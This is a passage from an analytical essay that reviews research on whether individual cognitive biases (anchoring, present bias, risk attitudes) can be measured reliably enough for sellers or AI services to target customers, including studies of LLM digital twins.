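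So 0.80 is a plausible but quite uncertain estimate. The safer conclusion is that 0.33 understates how stable people's underlying tendencies are.

### A lasting bias that a seller can't see

Even if 0.80 is exactly right, it describes the population and can't be used to identify which people are biased. Similarly, a statistician who weighed enough boxers on an imprecise bathroom scale could work out that their order by weight had stayed the same all year without knowing whether one particular boxer was heavier than another.

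The last bias in the table, undervaluing certainty, is an extreme case. People show this bias when they value a sure prize less than their other choices between gambles imply they should. The corrected correlation is 0.82, so the tendency seems to last. But the observed correlation is 0.02, so a person's score in the first round was almost useless for predicting her score in the second. A seller couldn't use that score because it contains too much noise, even if the tendency lasts.

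For a typical bias, the seller would do better than that, but not well. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.80, the reliability is 0.41 and scores follow a bell curve. A single score would then place about 72% of people in the correct half of the population on the day of the test, and about 67% three years later. Both figures are below the 75% that the coat shop needed. Most of the errors come from noise in the scores, which would be there even if nobody's biases changed.

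A test has to be more reliable if its results will be used later. A reliability of 0.50 would be enough for the shop on the day of the test, but three years later, when the true correlation has fallen to 0.80, the shop would need about 0.78. The gap between March and October is much shorter, so the shop would probably need a reliability between those two values.

A firm could try to infer people's biases from other information instead of testing them. Stango and Zinman measured how well demographics, cognitive skills, personality, patience and attitudes to risk together predicted each bias. After adjustment for the number of predictors, these explained 6% of the variation on average. The figure was highest, at 22%, for overrating one's own intelligence. Personality alone explained about 1%. Wylie may have been right that a voter's personality lasts from one campaign to the next, but these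 results suggest that Cambridge Analytica could have learned very little from it about that voter's biases.

Noise in the bias scores makes these percentages too low. If only about 41% of the variation was real rather than noise, then 6% of the total is about 15% of the real variation. That is still a weak basis for a profile, and most firms know much less about their customers than these economists knew about their volunteers.

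### Have psychologists built better tests?

Stango and Zinman tested 25 biases in an hour, so longer and more careful tests might do better. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) reviewed attempts to build such tests and found that research on individual differences had gone ahead despite a shortage of sound measures.

Many researchers have asked people one question for each of a dozen or so biases and added up the results. Berthet reports that these total scores had a reliability of 0.48 for a set of 15 tasks, and 0.37 and 0.23 for two versions of a set of 13. Scores this unreliable would be little help to a seller who wanted to give each customer a single rating for how biased they are.

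The best tests measure one bias at a time and ask several questions about it. In one project that Berthet describes, the psychologist Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues improved an older test of whether people change their minds when the same choice is presented as a gain or as a loss, a bias called framing. They added questions and, instead of making people pick one of two options, let them show on a six-point scale how strongly they preferred one. In another project, Teovanović and colleagues wrote tests with many questions for seven biases, and all but one had a reliability above 0.70. Berthet concluded that psychologists could reliably measure eight biases, including framing, overconfidence and the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it), but still lacked good tests for others, such as confirmation bias.

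But most of these figures measure internal consistency, or how well a person's answers to a test's questions agree with one another. Researchers can calculate it from a single sitting, so a test could have excellent internal consistency and still measure a mood that is gone the next morning. To learn whether a bias lasts, researchers have to test the same people again later.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested the same people twice. The internal consistency of their seven tests of decision-making ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, but the correlations between the first and second sittings were around 0.50. At that level, about 48 of every 100 people in the top quarter would still be there at the second sitting, compared with 39 in the surveys by Stango and Zinman. Better tests seem to give steadier scores, but some of the seven tests measured skills, such as applying a rule correctly, and skills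 may be steadier than biases.

A longer test doesn't always produce stable scores. Stango and Zinman measured six biases with tasks of more than ten choices, and the average rank correlation for those six was only 0.14, less than half the average for all 25 biases. This doesn't show that the extra choices lowered the correlation, because the short tests covered different biases and these six may have been harder to measure. The evidence Berthet reviewed supports his description of the whole field as "still in its infancy".

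### Impatience

Sellers and lenders stand to gain from customers' impatience. Someone with present bias will take a smaller sum today over a larger one later, but will wait for the larger sum if both payments are further off. She may therefore borrow now and regret it later. If present bias lasted and a lender could detect it, he would know which customers to tempt with loans.

Meier and Sprenger's *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015) reports a two-year field study in which about 1,400 people chose between sooner and later payments of real money. The average choices were the same in both years. The researchers described the correlations for individuals as high by existing standards, but some people's preferences seemed unstable, and linking the choices to tax records did not explain why.

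Those existing standards are not very demanding. Stango and Zinman report a correlation of 0.36 over one year for Meier and Sprenger's measure of present bias, and 0.25 for long-run patience. In their own survey, the correlations were 0.04 for present bias and 0.29 for patience. They also cite another study of the American Life Panel, which found a correlation of 0.03 over about 16 months for a similar measure of short-run impatience.

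The gap between 0.36 and 0.04 may be due more to method than to time. Meier and Sprenger paid people for their choices and used lists in which each row offered a sooner or a later payment. Stango and Zinman asked people to divide imaginary tokens between two dates. In their survey, 26% of people counted as present-biased and 36% as biased in the opposite direction, but only 3% and 5% were off by more than 20 percentage points. With so many people near the dividing line, small inconsistencies can turn a present-biased person into a future-biased one. Even after correction for measurement error, the correlation for present bias was only 0.26, the lowest of the 25, with a wide margin of error. A lender using the token task would learn almost nothing about how tempted a particular borrower would be three years later.

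### Asking people what they do

Researchers have far more data on willingness to take risks. It is not a bias, because someone who enjoys risk isn't necessarily making a mistake, but economists measure it with the same kinds of choices they use to measure biases. They can also compare these choices with what people report about themselves.

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 579,114 people in long-running surveys that measured appetite for risk in 358 different ways. They sorted the measures into three kinds. Some were questions about people's attitudes, such as how willing they are in general to take risks. Others were questions about how often people did particular things, such as drinking alcohol. The rest were choice tasks, in which people picked between gambles or played a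 game such as pumping up an imaginary balloon that might burst.

In a statistical model that separates random error from real change over time, average reliability was 0.61 for stated attitudes, 0.60 for reported behaviour and 0.25 for choice tasks. A measure with a reliability of 0.25 would correctly place about two-thirds of people in the upper or lower half of the population.

Reliability was low for every type of choice task. Tasks about investment were the most reliable, at only 0.33, and tasks about insurance reached 0.21. There were fewer data on choice tasks than on the other measures. The gaps between tests were also generally shorter, which should have made it easier for people to repeat their earlier choices.

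The reliability of reported behaviour varied much more. Questions about smoking had a reliability of 0.91, while questions about unethical behaviour had a reliability of 0.18. This is probably because smokers usually smoke every day and know that they do, whereas people may rarely get the chance to act unethically, and may not admit it when they do.

People can be consistently wrong about themselves, but the comparison suggests that low reliability comes partly from the tasks researchers use, and that people may be more predictable than their scores on those tasks. Stango and Zinman saw the same pattern among their 845 adults. The correlation over three years was 0.59 for people's ratings of their own willingness to take financial risks, and 0.38 for their choices between a safe income and a risky one.

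A lasting habit such as smoking may be more useful to a firm than any score from a choice task. The firm can also observe smoking directly, through a customer's weekly cigarette purchases, whereas it would have to infer her loss aversion from a handful of choices that she might have made for many other reasons.

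## Does a bias shown in one situation appear in the next?

A tobacco company that tracks a smoker's purchases is predicting more of the same behaviour, but the coat shop has to predict what a customer will pay for a coat from how she bid for a lamp. The shop's prediction requires transfer, meaning that a bias measured in one task or setting predicts the same person's behaviour in another.

A bias can last in one situation without appearing in others. For example, someone who once worked in a clothes shop but knows nothing about lamps might overbid for lamps all her life and never overpay for a coat.

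### From one anchor to another

Anchoring is convenient for testing transfer because researchers often ask each volunteer several anchoring questions on different subjects. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, pooled data from 41 such studies with 9,825 participants. In one typical question, a researcher asks whether the Rio Grande is longer or shorter than 5,000 miles, then asks for its length (actually 1,885 miles). In another, she asks whether more or fewer than 100 babies are born each day in the United States, then asks for the number (about 10,000). If some people are generally easy to anchor, those who guess close to 5,000 miles for the river should also guess close to 100 for the births.

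People who were more susceptible to a bias on one question were only slightly more likely to be susceptible to it on another. The researchers scored people's susceptibility in up to four ways in each study, producing 146 sets of scores. The average correlation between a person's scores on different questions was about 0.13, or 0.137 in the statistical model that combined the studies. Only 33 of the 146 correlations were above 0.3, a common minimum for a usable test. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.137 means that someone in the more susceptible half on one question has about a 54% chance of being in the more susceptible half on another.

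Researchers can make up for weak questions by asking more of them. Suppose that a share r of the variation in each answer is common to all the questions, and the rest is unrelated from one question to the next. When researchers average k answers, the common part stays the same size but the unrelated part shrinks to (1 − r) ÷ k. The common part as a share of the total is then the reliability of the average:

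reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. The typical study in the collection had six questions, which gives a reliability of about 0.49 when r is 0.137. Reaching 0.80 would take about 25 questions, or between 16 and 47 given the margin of error around 0.137.

The table shows the effect of asking more questions, again assuming bell curves. The third column is about a person's general susceptibility to anchors, and the last is about her answer to one new anchoring question.

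| Questions asked | Reliability | Placed in the correct half for general susceptibility | Placed in the correct half for the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 62% | 54% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 75% | 58% |
| 25 | 0.80 | 85% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.94 | 92% | 62% |

The last column hardly rises after 25 questions, because general susceptibility accounts for so little of any one answer. Some of the remaining variation is luck, which would matter less to a shop that makes many sales. But some may be a lasting feature of how a person responds to a particular subject, such as lamps, which questions about other subjects can't measure. These studies generally asked each question once, so they can't show how much of the variation is luck and how much is lasting.

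### Consistent scores that may not measure anchoring

In some of the 41 studies, people's scores were much more consistent than in the average study. Röseler and colleagues found that most of these scores were probably measuring something other than susceptibility to anchors, such as a tendency to guess high. Suppose the true answers to two questions are 10 and 50, and the anchors are 20 and 100. A person who tends to guess high will land near both anchors and look very susceptible, although she might have given the same answers without them. A shop could make the same mistake about a rich customer who pays a lot for everything.

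The highest correlation in the collection, 0.93, came from one of only two exceptions to this pattern. In that study, people saw a single anchor and then said, in one sitting, what they would pay for each of three hotels. This is close to asking one question three times, so it is little evidence that a bias carries over to a new situation.

To avoid the problem, researchers can give each person some anchors that are too high and some that are too low. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, did this with 78 people, using questions on 17 very different subjects, including the weight of a polar bear and the number of sugar cubes in a bottle of Coca-Cola. Each person saw a high anchor (1.8 times the true value) on about half the questions and a low anchor (the true value divided by 1.8) on the rest. The researchers explained anchoring beforehand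 and asked people to resist it, but the anchors still shifted the average answer on 14 of the 17 questions.

With 17 questions and an average correlation of 0.137, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.73. Weber and Röseler scored susceptibility in four ways and found a reliability of zero for three of them and 0.15 for the fourth. This suggests that even the low average correlation in the earlier studies came partly from people's habit of guessing high or low.

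The sample was small, and the questions were so varied that they may have made consistency unusually hard to find. For instance, Russia and the United States are only 4 kilometres apart at their closest point, but people who forget about Alaska may guess thousands of kilometres whether the anchor is 2 or 7. However, people who said they had guessed blindly were generally no more anchored than people with a rough idea of the answer, so differences in knowledge don't seem to explain the result. Consistency across subjects also matters for targeting, because a shop that sells both lamps and coats needs a customer's bias to apply to both.

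Röseler and colleagues list several possible explanations for the low correlations. Anchors may affect everyone about equally, a person's susceptibility may change rapidly, or other traits may obscure it. There may also be no general susceptibility to anchoring.

### When people give their own estimate first

Researchers have got more reliable anchoring scores by asking for an estimate before they mention an anchor. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, Teovanović (2019) first had 236 students answer 24 general knowledge questions without anchors. A computer program then set an anchor between 20% and 80% above or below each student's answer. The students said whether the true answer was higher or lower than the anchor, and then gave a final estimate. They moved towards the anchor in 55% of cases, and their scores had a reliability of 0.71.

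That figure is high mainly because the test was long. The average correlation between questions was only 0.11, no higher than in the studies that Röseler and colleagues pooled. At that level, even a score based on all 24 questions would be right only about 59% of the time about whether a student falls in the upper or lower half of the group on a new question.

Other researchers have built shorter versions. Berthet got a reliability of 0.68 from 12 questions in which people gave their own estimate first. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023), a later review of 108 studies, lists an anchoring task with a correlation of 0.63 between two sittings, which is good for this field. In the review, most published reliabilities for bias tasks were above 0.70. But only 14 of the 78 studies that asked several questions about a bias reported a reliability, and Berthet and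 de Gardelle warn that researchers may be more likely to publish the good figures.

Röseler and colleagues left estimate-first studies out of their analysis because they doubt that these studies measure anchoring. They argue that a person's own first estimate is an anchor too, so someone who refuses to change her answer may be anchored to her own number rather than immune to anchoring. Her score would then reflect how much weight she gives to outside information compared with her own opinion, which is closer to trust in advice than to anchoring. This objection fits the many studies in which people know that the number is advice. It applies less to the study by Teovanović, who just asked whether the answer was above or below the number.

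Many shoppers have a rough idea of what a coat is worth before they see the "was" price, and they may treat that price as information, so an estimate-first task could be closer to shopping than the Rio Grande question is. If trust in outside numbers carried over from one product to another, the shop could exploit it whatever psychologists called it. But Teovanović's scores came from general knowledge questions, and they don't show whether the students who moved furthest towards his anchors would also pay more for a coat.

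### The same bias in a different story

Many biases have a standard test question, and psychologists often swap one version for another on the assumption that both measure the same weakness. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*. They wrote two versions of a survey on 13 biases, both set in business, and gave each of 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian students, one of the two. In one question, for example, a broker who usually makes a profit on 60% of deals has just failed nine times in a row, and respondents estimate the chance that the tenth deal will succeed.

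The wording made a large difference. In one version, 49% of people avoided the anchoring error, and in the other, 76% did. For the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone, 32% answered correctly in one version and 8% in the other.

The researchers then gave 527 English speakers one of three surveys, each with a different version of the same seven tasks from earlier research. One task tests whether people realise that small samples are less reliable than large ones. The share who got it right was 28%, 17% or 82%, depending on the version.

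A harder version could still rank people in the same order, so these figures alone don't show that the biases failed to transfer. Each person took only one survey, so the researchers couldn't check directly whether people who made a mistake in one version would also make it in another. Instead, they looked at which biases went together. In the second study, people who ignored background statistics also tended to commit the gambler's fallacy in one survey, but the conjunction fallacy in another. These patterns should have been similar if the versions were interchangeable, but with only one question per bias, they could also have differed by chance. So the results are a good reason not to assume that biases transfer between situations, but they don't show how much they do.

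Tests of cognitive control have a similar problem. When psychologists give the same people the Stroop and flanker tasks, they often find correlations close to zero. Noise is part of the reason. With the reliabilities that Hedge and colleagues reported, even a perfect link between people's true scores would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.5 or 0.6. That much noise would weaken a strong link but not hide it. But many studies use fewer trials than Hedge and colleagues did, and Rouder and colleagues concluded that existing data are generally too noisy to show how closely the two abilities are related. A seller could predict little from a customer's Stroop score about how she would do on the flanker task, and probably less about whether she would stick to her budget.

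Some simpler tendencies do seem to transfer between situations. *Isomorphic decisional biases across perceptual tasks* (Treviño, Castiello and colleagues, 2021) found that people who chose between two options in tests of perception showed similar habits, such as favouring one side, on different days and in different tasks. But the tasks all required the same kind of choice, so they were much more alike than a decision about a lamp and a decision about a coat.

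### Are some people prone to every kind of error?

If single biases transfer poorly, a seller might instead look for customers who are easy to mislead in general. Some of the best evidence that such people exist comes from the surveys in which the same 845 adults answered the same questions three years apart. *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2020) uses these surveys to study how 17 biases relate to one another. The median person showed 10 of the 17, and about 95% showed at least six.

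People who were more biased in one way tended to be more biased in others. After the economists corrected for measurement error, the average correlation between two biases was 0.13. It rose to 0.25 for biases they had grouped on theoretical grounds, such as three kinds of overconfidence. By comparison, the average correlation among four tests of cognitive skill was 0.58.

The 0.13 correlation between different biases is corrected for noise, so it isn't comparable to the similar figure for anchoring, which comes from raw answers to questions about one bias. Without the correction, the 0.13 would be only about 0.05, if the scores are as noisy as the three-year comparison implied. At a correlation of 0.13, a seller who measured one bias perfectly would place about 54% of customers in the correct half for another bias. A seller who used the actual scores would do barely better than chance.

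Stango and Zinman also used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies that could explain why many scores go together. If each person had one general level of proneness to error, one factor would explain most of the pattern, as it does for intelligence tests. Stango and Zinman settled on eight factors for 29 measures of biases, skills, personality and attitudes to risk and delay. They describe choosing the number of factors as "as much art as science", and the journal version, *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less* (2023), uses 20 measures and four factors. They link these four to mistaken beliefs, inconsistent decisions, impatience and attitudes to risk. The first two are strongly correlated, and both are more common among people with weaker cognitive skills.

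Psychologists disagree about whether a general factor exists, and the answer partly depends on which tests they include. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, found that scores on six tests of decision-making could reasonably be combined into one. When they added four tests of biases, two factors fitted better. One seemed to reflect gaps in what people know about reasoning, and the other unhelpful ideas they had picked up. In Berthet's earlier study of eight biases, no two correlated above 0.22, and two factors together explained only 22% of the variation.

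The Cognitive Reflection Test is a much quicker way to look for error-prone people. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who resist the first answer also tend to make fewer mistakes on some other problems, and *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* cites several such findings for the conjunction fallacy and for ignoring background statistics.

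The test would help the coat shop very little. The meta-analyses in Röseler's *Anchoring Effects* (2021) found no evidence that cognitive reflection, intelligence, self-control or any of the five main personality traits predicts who is easily anchored. Researchers may have measured anchoring too poorly to find a link, but a shop using the same measures would have the same problem. The original test also has only three questions. Among Teovanović's students, 84% got all three wrong, so he could not rank most of the group.

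Cognitive skill may be a more practical target than cognitive reflection. Skill scores were much steadier over three years than bias scores, and customers reveal some of their skill in how they write and what they ask. But the average correlation between skills and biases in the 2020 paper was only −0.25, even after correction for measurement error. A seller who treated the less skilled half of customers as the more biased half would be right about 58% of the time for a typical bias. For loss aversion, the seller would do worse than chance, because it was more common among people with stronger skills, so "don't miss out" warnings aimed at the least numerate customers would tend to reach the wrong people.

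General skill could still matter for products that are hard to understand, such as loans with complicated fees. Stango and Zinman report in the journal version of their paper that cognitive skills and three of the four factors were strongly related to how people were doing in areas such as household finance and health. Other evidence is mixed. Berthet and de Gardelle describe one project in which people with better scores on decision-making tests reported fewer bad outcomes in their lives, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence. In another, scores on bias tasks didn't predict such outcomes, and personality was a better predictor.

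Even when general skill predicts costly mistakes, a lender who can hide the same fee in every contract doesn't need to profile customers unless the fee drives careful ones away.

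## Can more data make one person's biases measurable?

Most laboratory tests of biases and cognitive control take a few minutes, whereas an AI service may hold years of one person's messages, searches and purchases. Random noise averages out as data accumulate, so a difference between two people that is too small to detect in a short test might be clear after a thousand observations. This is a good reason to think AI could measure individual biases where psychologists have struggled to. Whether it can depends on how many observations the service needs and whether ordinary records can measure a bias as an experiment does.

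### How many trials does it take?

Suppose a person does L trials in each of the two conditions of a test like the Stroop task. Averaging the L trials in a condition divides the variance of the trial noise by L. Subtracting one average from the other adds their noise variances, so the noise in the person's difference score has 2/L times the variance of the noise in a single trial.

Let g be the spread of people's true effects divided by the trial noise, with both measured as standard deviations. The reliability of the scores is then:

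reliability = g² ÷ (g² + 2/L)

In *Attentional control data collection*, Haaf, Hoffstadt and Lesche (2025) estimated g for 64 data sets from the Stroop task, the flanker task and similar tests, with 9,978 participants in all. The median was 0.12, or about one to eight, close to what Rouder and colleagues had found. The table applies the formula to that value. Its last column assumes bell curves, as before.

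| Trials in each condition | Reliability | People placed in the correct half |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.22 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.42 | 72% |
| 400 | 0.74 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 89% |

A tester would have to run about 140 trials per condition to reach the reliability of 0.50 that the coat shop needed. Haaf and colleagues recommend at least 400. They didn't search for data sets systematically, but their results fit the formula well. Studies with more trials had higher reliability, while g was unrelated to the number of trials. They also found that studies with many participants tend to give each person fewer trials, so some of the low reliabilities in the literature come from tests that were too short.

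Testing more people doesn't make each person's score more reliable. If a firm had 40 trials per condition from each of 100 million customers, its scores for individuals would still have a reliability of 0.22. The firm might also overestimate how much its customers differ. With the typical values Rouder and colleagues found, people's true effects have a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, but after 40 trials per condition their scores would have a standard deviation of about 51 milliseconds.

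In *Precise individual measures of inhibitory control* (2025), the psychologists Hyejin Lee, Derek Smith, Caterina Gratton and colleagues collected far more data per person than usual. Nine people each came for 36 sessions and did two of four tests each time, according to the Beckman Institute at the University of Illinois, where Lee and Gratton work. The researchers estimated that a precise score for one person takes about 1,000 trials, or roughly an hour of testing. A standard flanker test from the US National Institutes of Health uses 40 trials. If the trials are split evenly between the two conditions, the formula gives a reliability of 0.78 for 1,000 trials and 0.13 for 40.

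More data can therefore make one person's biases measurable on tests like these. An hour of careful testing can show how people differ, and many people spend far more time than that on their phones.

### Can better tests and statistics reduce the number?

A tester can also raise g by designing tasks on which people differ more. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023), Kucina, Wells and colleagues put the arrows in the flanker task close together and moved them slightly from trial to trial, so that people couldn't fix their eyes on the middle one. In some versions, they also asked people on a third of the trials to report the information they had been trying to ignore, which stopped them from shutting it out by, for instance, blurring their eyes.

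The best versions needed far fewer trials. One flanker task needed 72 trials in total to reach a reliability of about 0.81, compared with 614 for the flanker data from Hedge and colleagues. Kucina and colleagues call this level 0.9, but their formula for the number of trials uses the square of that figure. Volunteers did the task as a video game in which the arrows showed where an enemy was hiding. Plain versions worked about as well, so the game doesn't explain the reliability, but the game does suggest that a company could measure players' cognitive control without their noticing.

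These figures come from a single sitting, and Kucina and colleagues expect reliability would be lower if people were retested later. They also found that people became more alike with practice. The formula assumes that g stays the same, so it overestimates how much a very long test helps.

Some difference scores are already reliable. In *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control?*, Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues point to switching costs, the extra time people need to switch from one task to another. These have a median reliability of 0.82, and people's costs in one version of the test predict their costs in others quite well. Tests of the ability to ignore distractions, such as the Stroop and flanker tasks, don't predict one another in this way, so Rey-Mermet and colleagues argue that researchers need a better theory of what these tests measure as well as more precise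 scores.

A hierarchical model can also get more from the same data by analysing every trial from every person together. It estimates how much each person's responses vary by chance and how much people really differ, then moves each person's score towards the group average, going further when the data are noisier. For example, if scores have a reliability of 0.22 and a woman's measured flanker effect is 50 milliseconds above average, the model would estimate her true effect at only about 11 milliseconds above average.

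Snijder, Tang and colleagues, in *On the Psychometric Evaluation of Cognitive Control Tasks*, found poor reliability when they used ordinary scores from a set of cognitive control tasks, but good to excellent test-retest reliability for almost every task when they used hierarchical models on the same data. The higher figure estimates how closely people's true effects match between sessions once the model has removed the trial noise. Like Stango and Zinman's corrected figure of 0.80, it is evidence that the tendency lasts, not that any one person's score is accurate. In the simplest case, where everyone has done the same number of equally noisy trials, the model moves all the scores by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged.

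Rouder and colleagues hoped hierarchical models would solve the problem of noise, but were disappointed. They simulated 200 people doing two tasks with 100 trials per condition, and set the true correlation between the tasks at 0.2. The models' estimates ranged from −0.29 to 0.58. With real data from a Stroop task and a flanker task, they could infer only that the correlation was probably between −0.27 and 0.39. They concluded that the main benefit of these models is showing researchers how uncertain the results are.

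### Why a purchase history isn't a long experiment

The formula uses the number of trials, but most of what an AI service records about a person is not a trial. Rouder and colleagues reserve "task" for a true experiment, in which two conditions differ only in what the researcher wants to study. A purchase history rarely contains such a comparison.

Suppose a customer bought five of the 20 coats she looked at with a "was" price on the label, and one of the 20 without. She may be easy to anchor, but the labelled coats were also cheaper, because the shop uses these labels for coats in its sale. The sale was in January, when the weather was cold and she had money from Christmas. Another ten years of the same records would give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of the label, the discount and the time of year, but wouldn't show how much of it was due to the label.

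The customer also changes as the records accumulate. She may notice that the same coat has been "reduced" since March and stop believing the labels. The formula assumes that every trial measures the same fixed effect, so it doesn't apply if that effect shrinks as she learns.

Her circumstances change too. If she gets a better job, has a child or moves somewhere warmer, her purchases from eight years ago reflect a budget or needs she no longer has. The shop can give recent purchases more weight, but that leaves it with less data.

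A platform can avoid the first problem by running its own experiments. If it randomly decides on each visit whether to show a customer the label, the discount and the weather will be the same on average with and without the label. But as with Instacart's price tests, one customer would have to go through many of these experiments before the platform learned how susceptible she is.

In the coat example, the label raised the chance of buying by 6 percentage points for half of the customers and lowered it by 2 points for the other half. Suppose customers buy on one visit in ten without the label. If the shop sorts them by whether the label seems to help more or less than average, it would need about 60 visits from each customer with the label and 60 without before its profiles beat showing the label to everyone. By then, the average customer would have bought 13 coats. The shop would need fewer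 visits if it showed the label by default and dropped it only for customers who had clearly reacted badly. During the test, it would also lose sales whenever it hid the label from someone who would have responded to it.

Firms that deal in small, frequent choices have a much easier job. A video app could randomize whether the next clip plays automatically to measure how strongly each viewer sticks with the default. Someone who watches 50 clips a day would provide 1,000 trials in under three weeks. If viewers differ in how strongly they stick with the default, the app could probably detect it and use the result immediately in the same setting. But to use the result to sell a viewer insurance, a firm would need the bias to carry over to insurance choices, and data from more clips can't show whether it does.

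### Predicting what a person will say

A language model might not need trials if it could infer a person's biases from her writing. Researchers have tested a version of this idea with digital twins, which are language models that receive information about a real person and answer questions as that person would.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and views. They also answered surveys and played five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games, which showed how consistent they were. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the participants' AI twins.

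The table compares twins given both the interviews and the surveys with two benchmarks. One is a guess made without any information about the individual, using the most common answer for attitudes and the average for the other two rows. The other is how well people matched their own earlier answers.

| What the twins predicted | Guess without personal information | Twins | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
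| Attitudes (share of answers that matched) | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality (average error on a scale from 1 to 5) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games (average error on a scale from 0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

For attitudes, the twins were about 92% as accurate as people's own retests. That ratio overstates how well the twins did, because always choosing the most common answer would score 75%. Personal information took the model about two-thirds of the way from that guess to people's own consistency. This is still impressive, and the model hadn't trained on anyone's answers to the questions it was predicting. An open-weight model that did train on other participants' answers reached 75.2%.

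Twins given only the interviews, without the surveys, matched 69.4% of people's attitudes. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, the figure fell only to 67.1%. A chatbot could therefore learn a lot about someone's views from less than half an hour of conversation if that person talked about their life and opinions as these volunteers did, but many people mostly ask chatbots for help with things like recipes or spreadsheets.

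Part of the twins' success came from simple inference. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one attitude question in ten, and information from which the model could infer an answer to about four in ten. For instance, if a man mentions that he is a full-time student, the model can guess that he has no supervisor at work.

In the games, however, adding interviews and surveys did not help the twins, whose predictions were no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. People's own retests were clearly more accurate, so random choices don't explain the twins' failure. The training that helped with attitudes reduced the error in the games to 0.24, but only by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone, which is no use for targeting.

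These games measure generosity and cooperation rather than biases, but they show that a model can predict a person's opinions well without being able to predict her choices when money is at stake.

### Predicting answers to bias questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, tested digital twins on biases more directly. Over several weeks, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions, including 16 classic bias experiments and a survey about whether they would buy 40 products at various prices. To predict each person's responses to the experiments and the price survey, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini that person's answers to the other questions.

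The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people's own retests and 59.2% for random guesses. Accuracy here measures how close two answers are. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, which counts as 83% accurate. A twin can therefore score well when most people give similar answers, even if it captures nothing about how they differ.

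In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a follow-up with the same volunteers, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics and luxury goods, and compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes. Twins given all of a person's earlier answers were 74.8% accurate. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion, were 74.6% accurate, and a model given no information about the person was 73.4% accurate.

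Correlations are more useful here because they show whether people who score high have twins that score high. The average correlation was 0.20 for the fully informed twins and 0.145 for twins given only demographic facts, so the personal answers added a little. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that a twin would correctly place its human above or below the median about 56% of the time.

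Newer models have not clearly done better on the bias experiments. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave the Twin-2K-500 data to six models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Most correlations between people and their twins on individual questions were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

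Some of this shortfall is due to noise in people's own answers. If the answers were as noisy as the bias scores in Stango and Zinman's survey, even a perfect prediction of everyone's true tendency would correlate with them at only about 0.64. That is still much higher than the twins' correlation. The models in this study were also smaller or older than today's best, and Park and colleagues had more success with attitudes when they used a stronger model and longer interviews. A stronger model might do better on biases too, although the one they used did not help with the games.

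### Predicting how far a person can be pushed

Even a very accurate twin might not identify who is easiest to exploit. Suppose Ann would pay $300 for a coat with the "was" label and $290 without it, while Bea would pay $90 with the label and $50 without it. A model given their incomes could predict both women's answers fairly well, and it would correctly predict that Ann will pay more. But the label adds $10 to what Ann will pay and $40 to what Bea will pay, so Bea is more susceptible to it. A model only has to predict one answer to predict an attitude or a purchase, but to predict susceptibility it has to predict the difference between two answers, only one of which the person usually gives.

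The Twin-2K-500 experiments on anchoring and framing can't show whether a model can do this, because each volunteer saw only one version of each experiment. When Toubia and colleagues repeated the experiments, they gave each volunteer the same version again, so someone who had seen a high anchor saw it a second time. The retest accuracy of 81.7% therefore measures how consistently people repeat their answers rather than how stable their biases are, and a twin with similar accuracy would not be evidence that a model can estimate any individual's bias.

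*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) examines whether a model can predict people's choices from earlier dialogue and a few demographic facts. It separately examines whether the predictions reproduce the group's biases, because a model can be accurate about individuals without capturing a bias. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a reanalysis of 12 comparisons from Twin-2K-500. It tests whether the twins reproduce the average difference between two versions of a question, and then whether a twin's answer carries information about the person it models.

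Twins have trouble reproducing even people's average biases. In one anchoring experiment, Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries are in the United Nations. Nearly 99% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, so the anchor had no effect on them. In another experiment, about 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected them from a 10% risk, while only 4% of twins refused it. In Zhang and Ma's tests, five of the six models each reproduced five to seven of the 16 effects seen in the human volunteers. The sixth, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11, so this weakness may not last.

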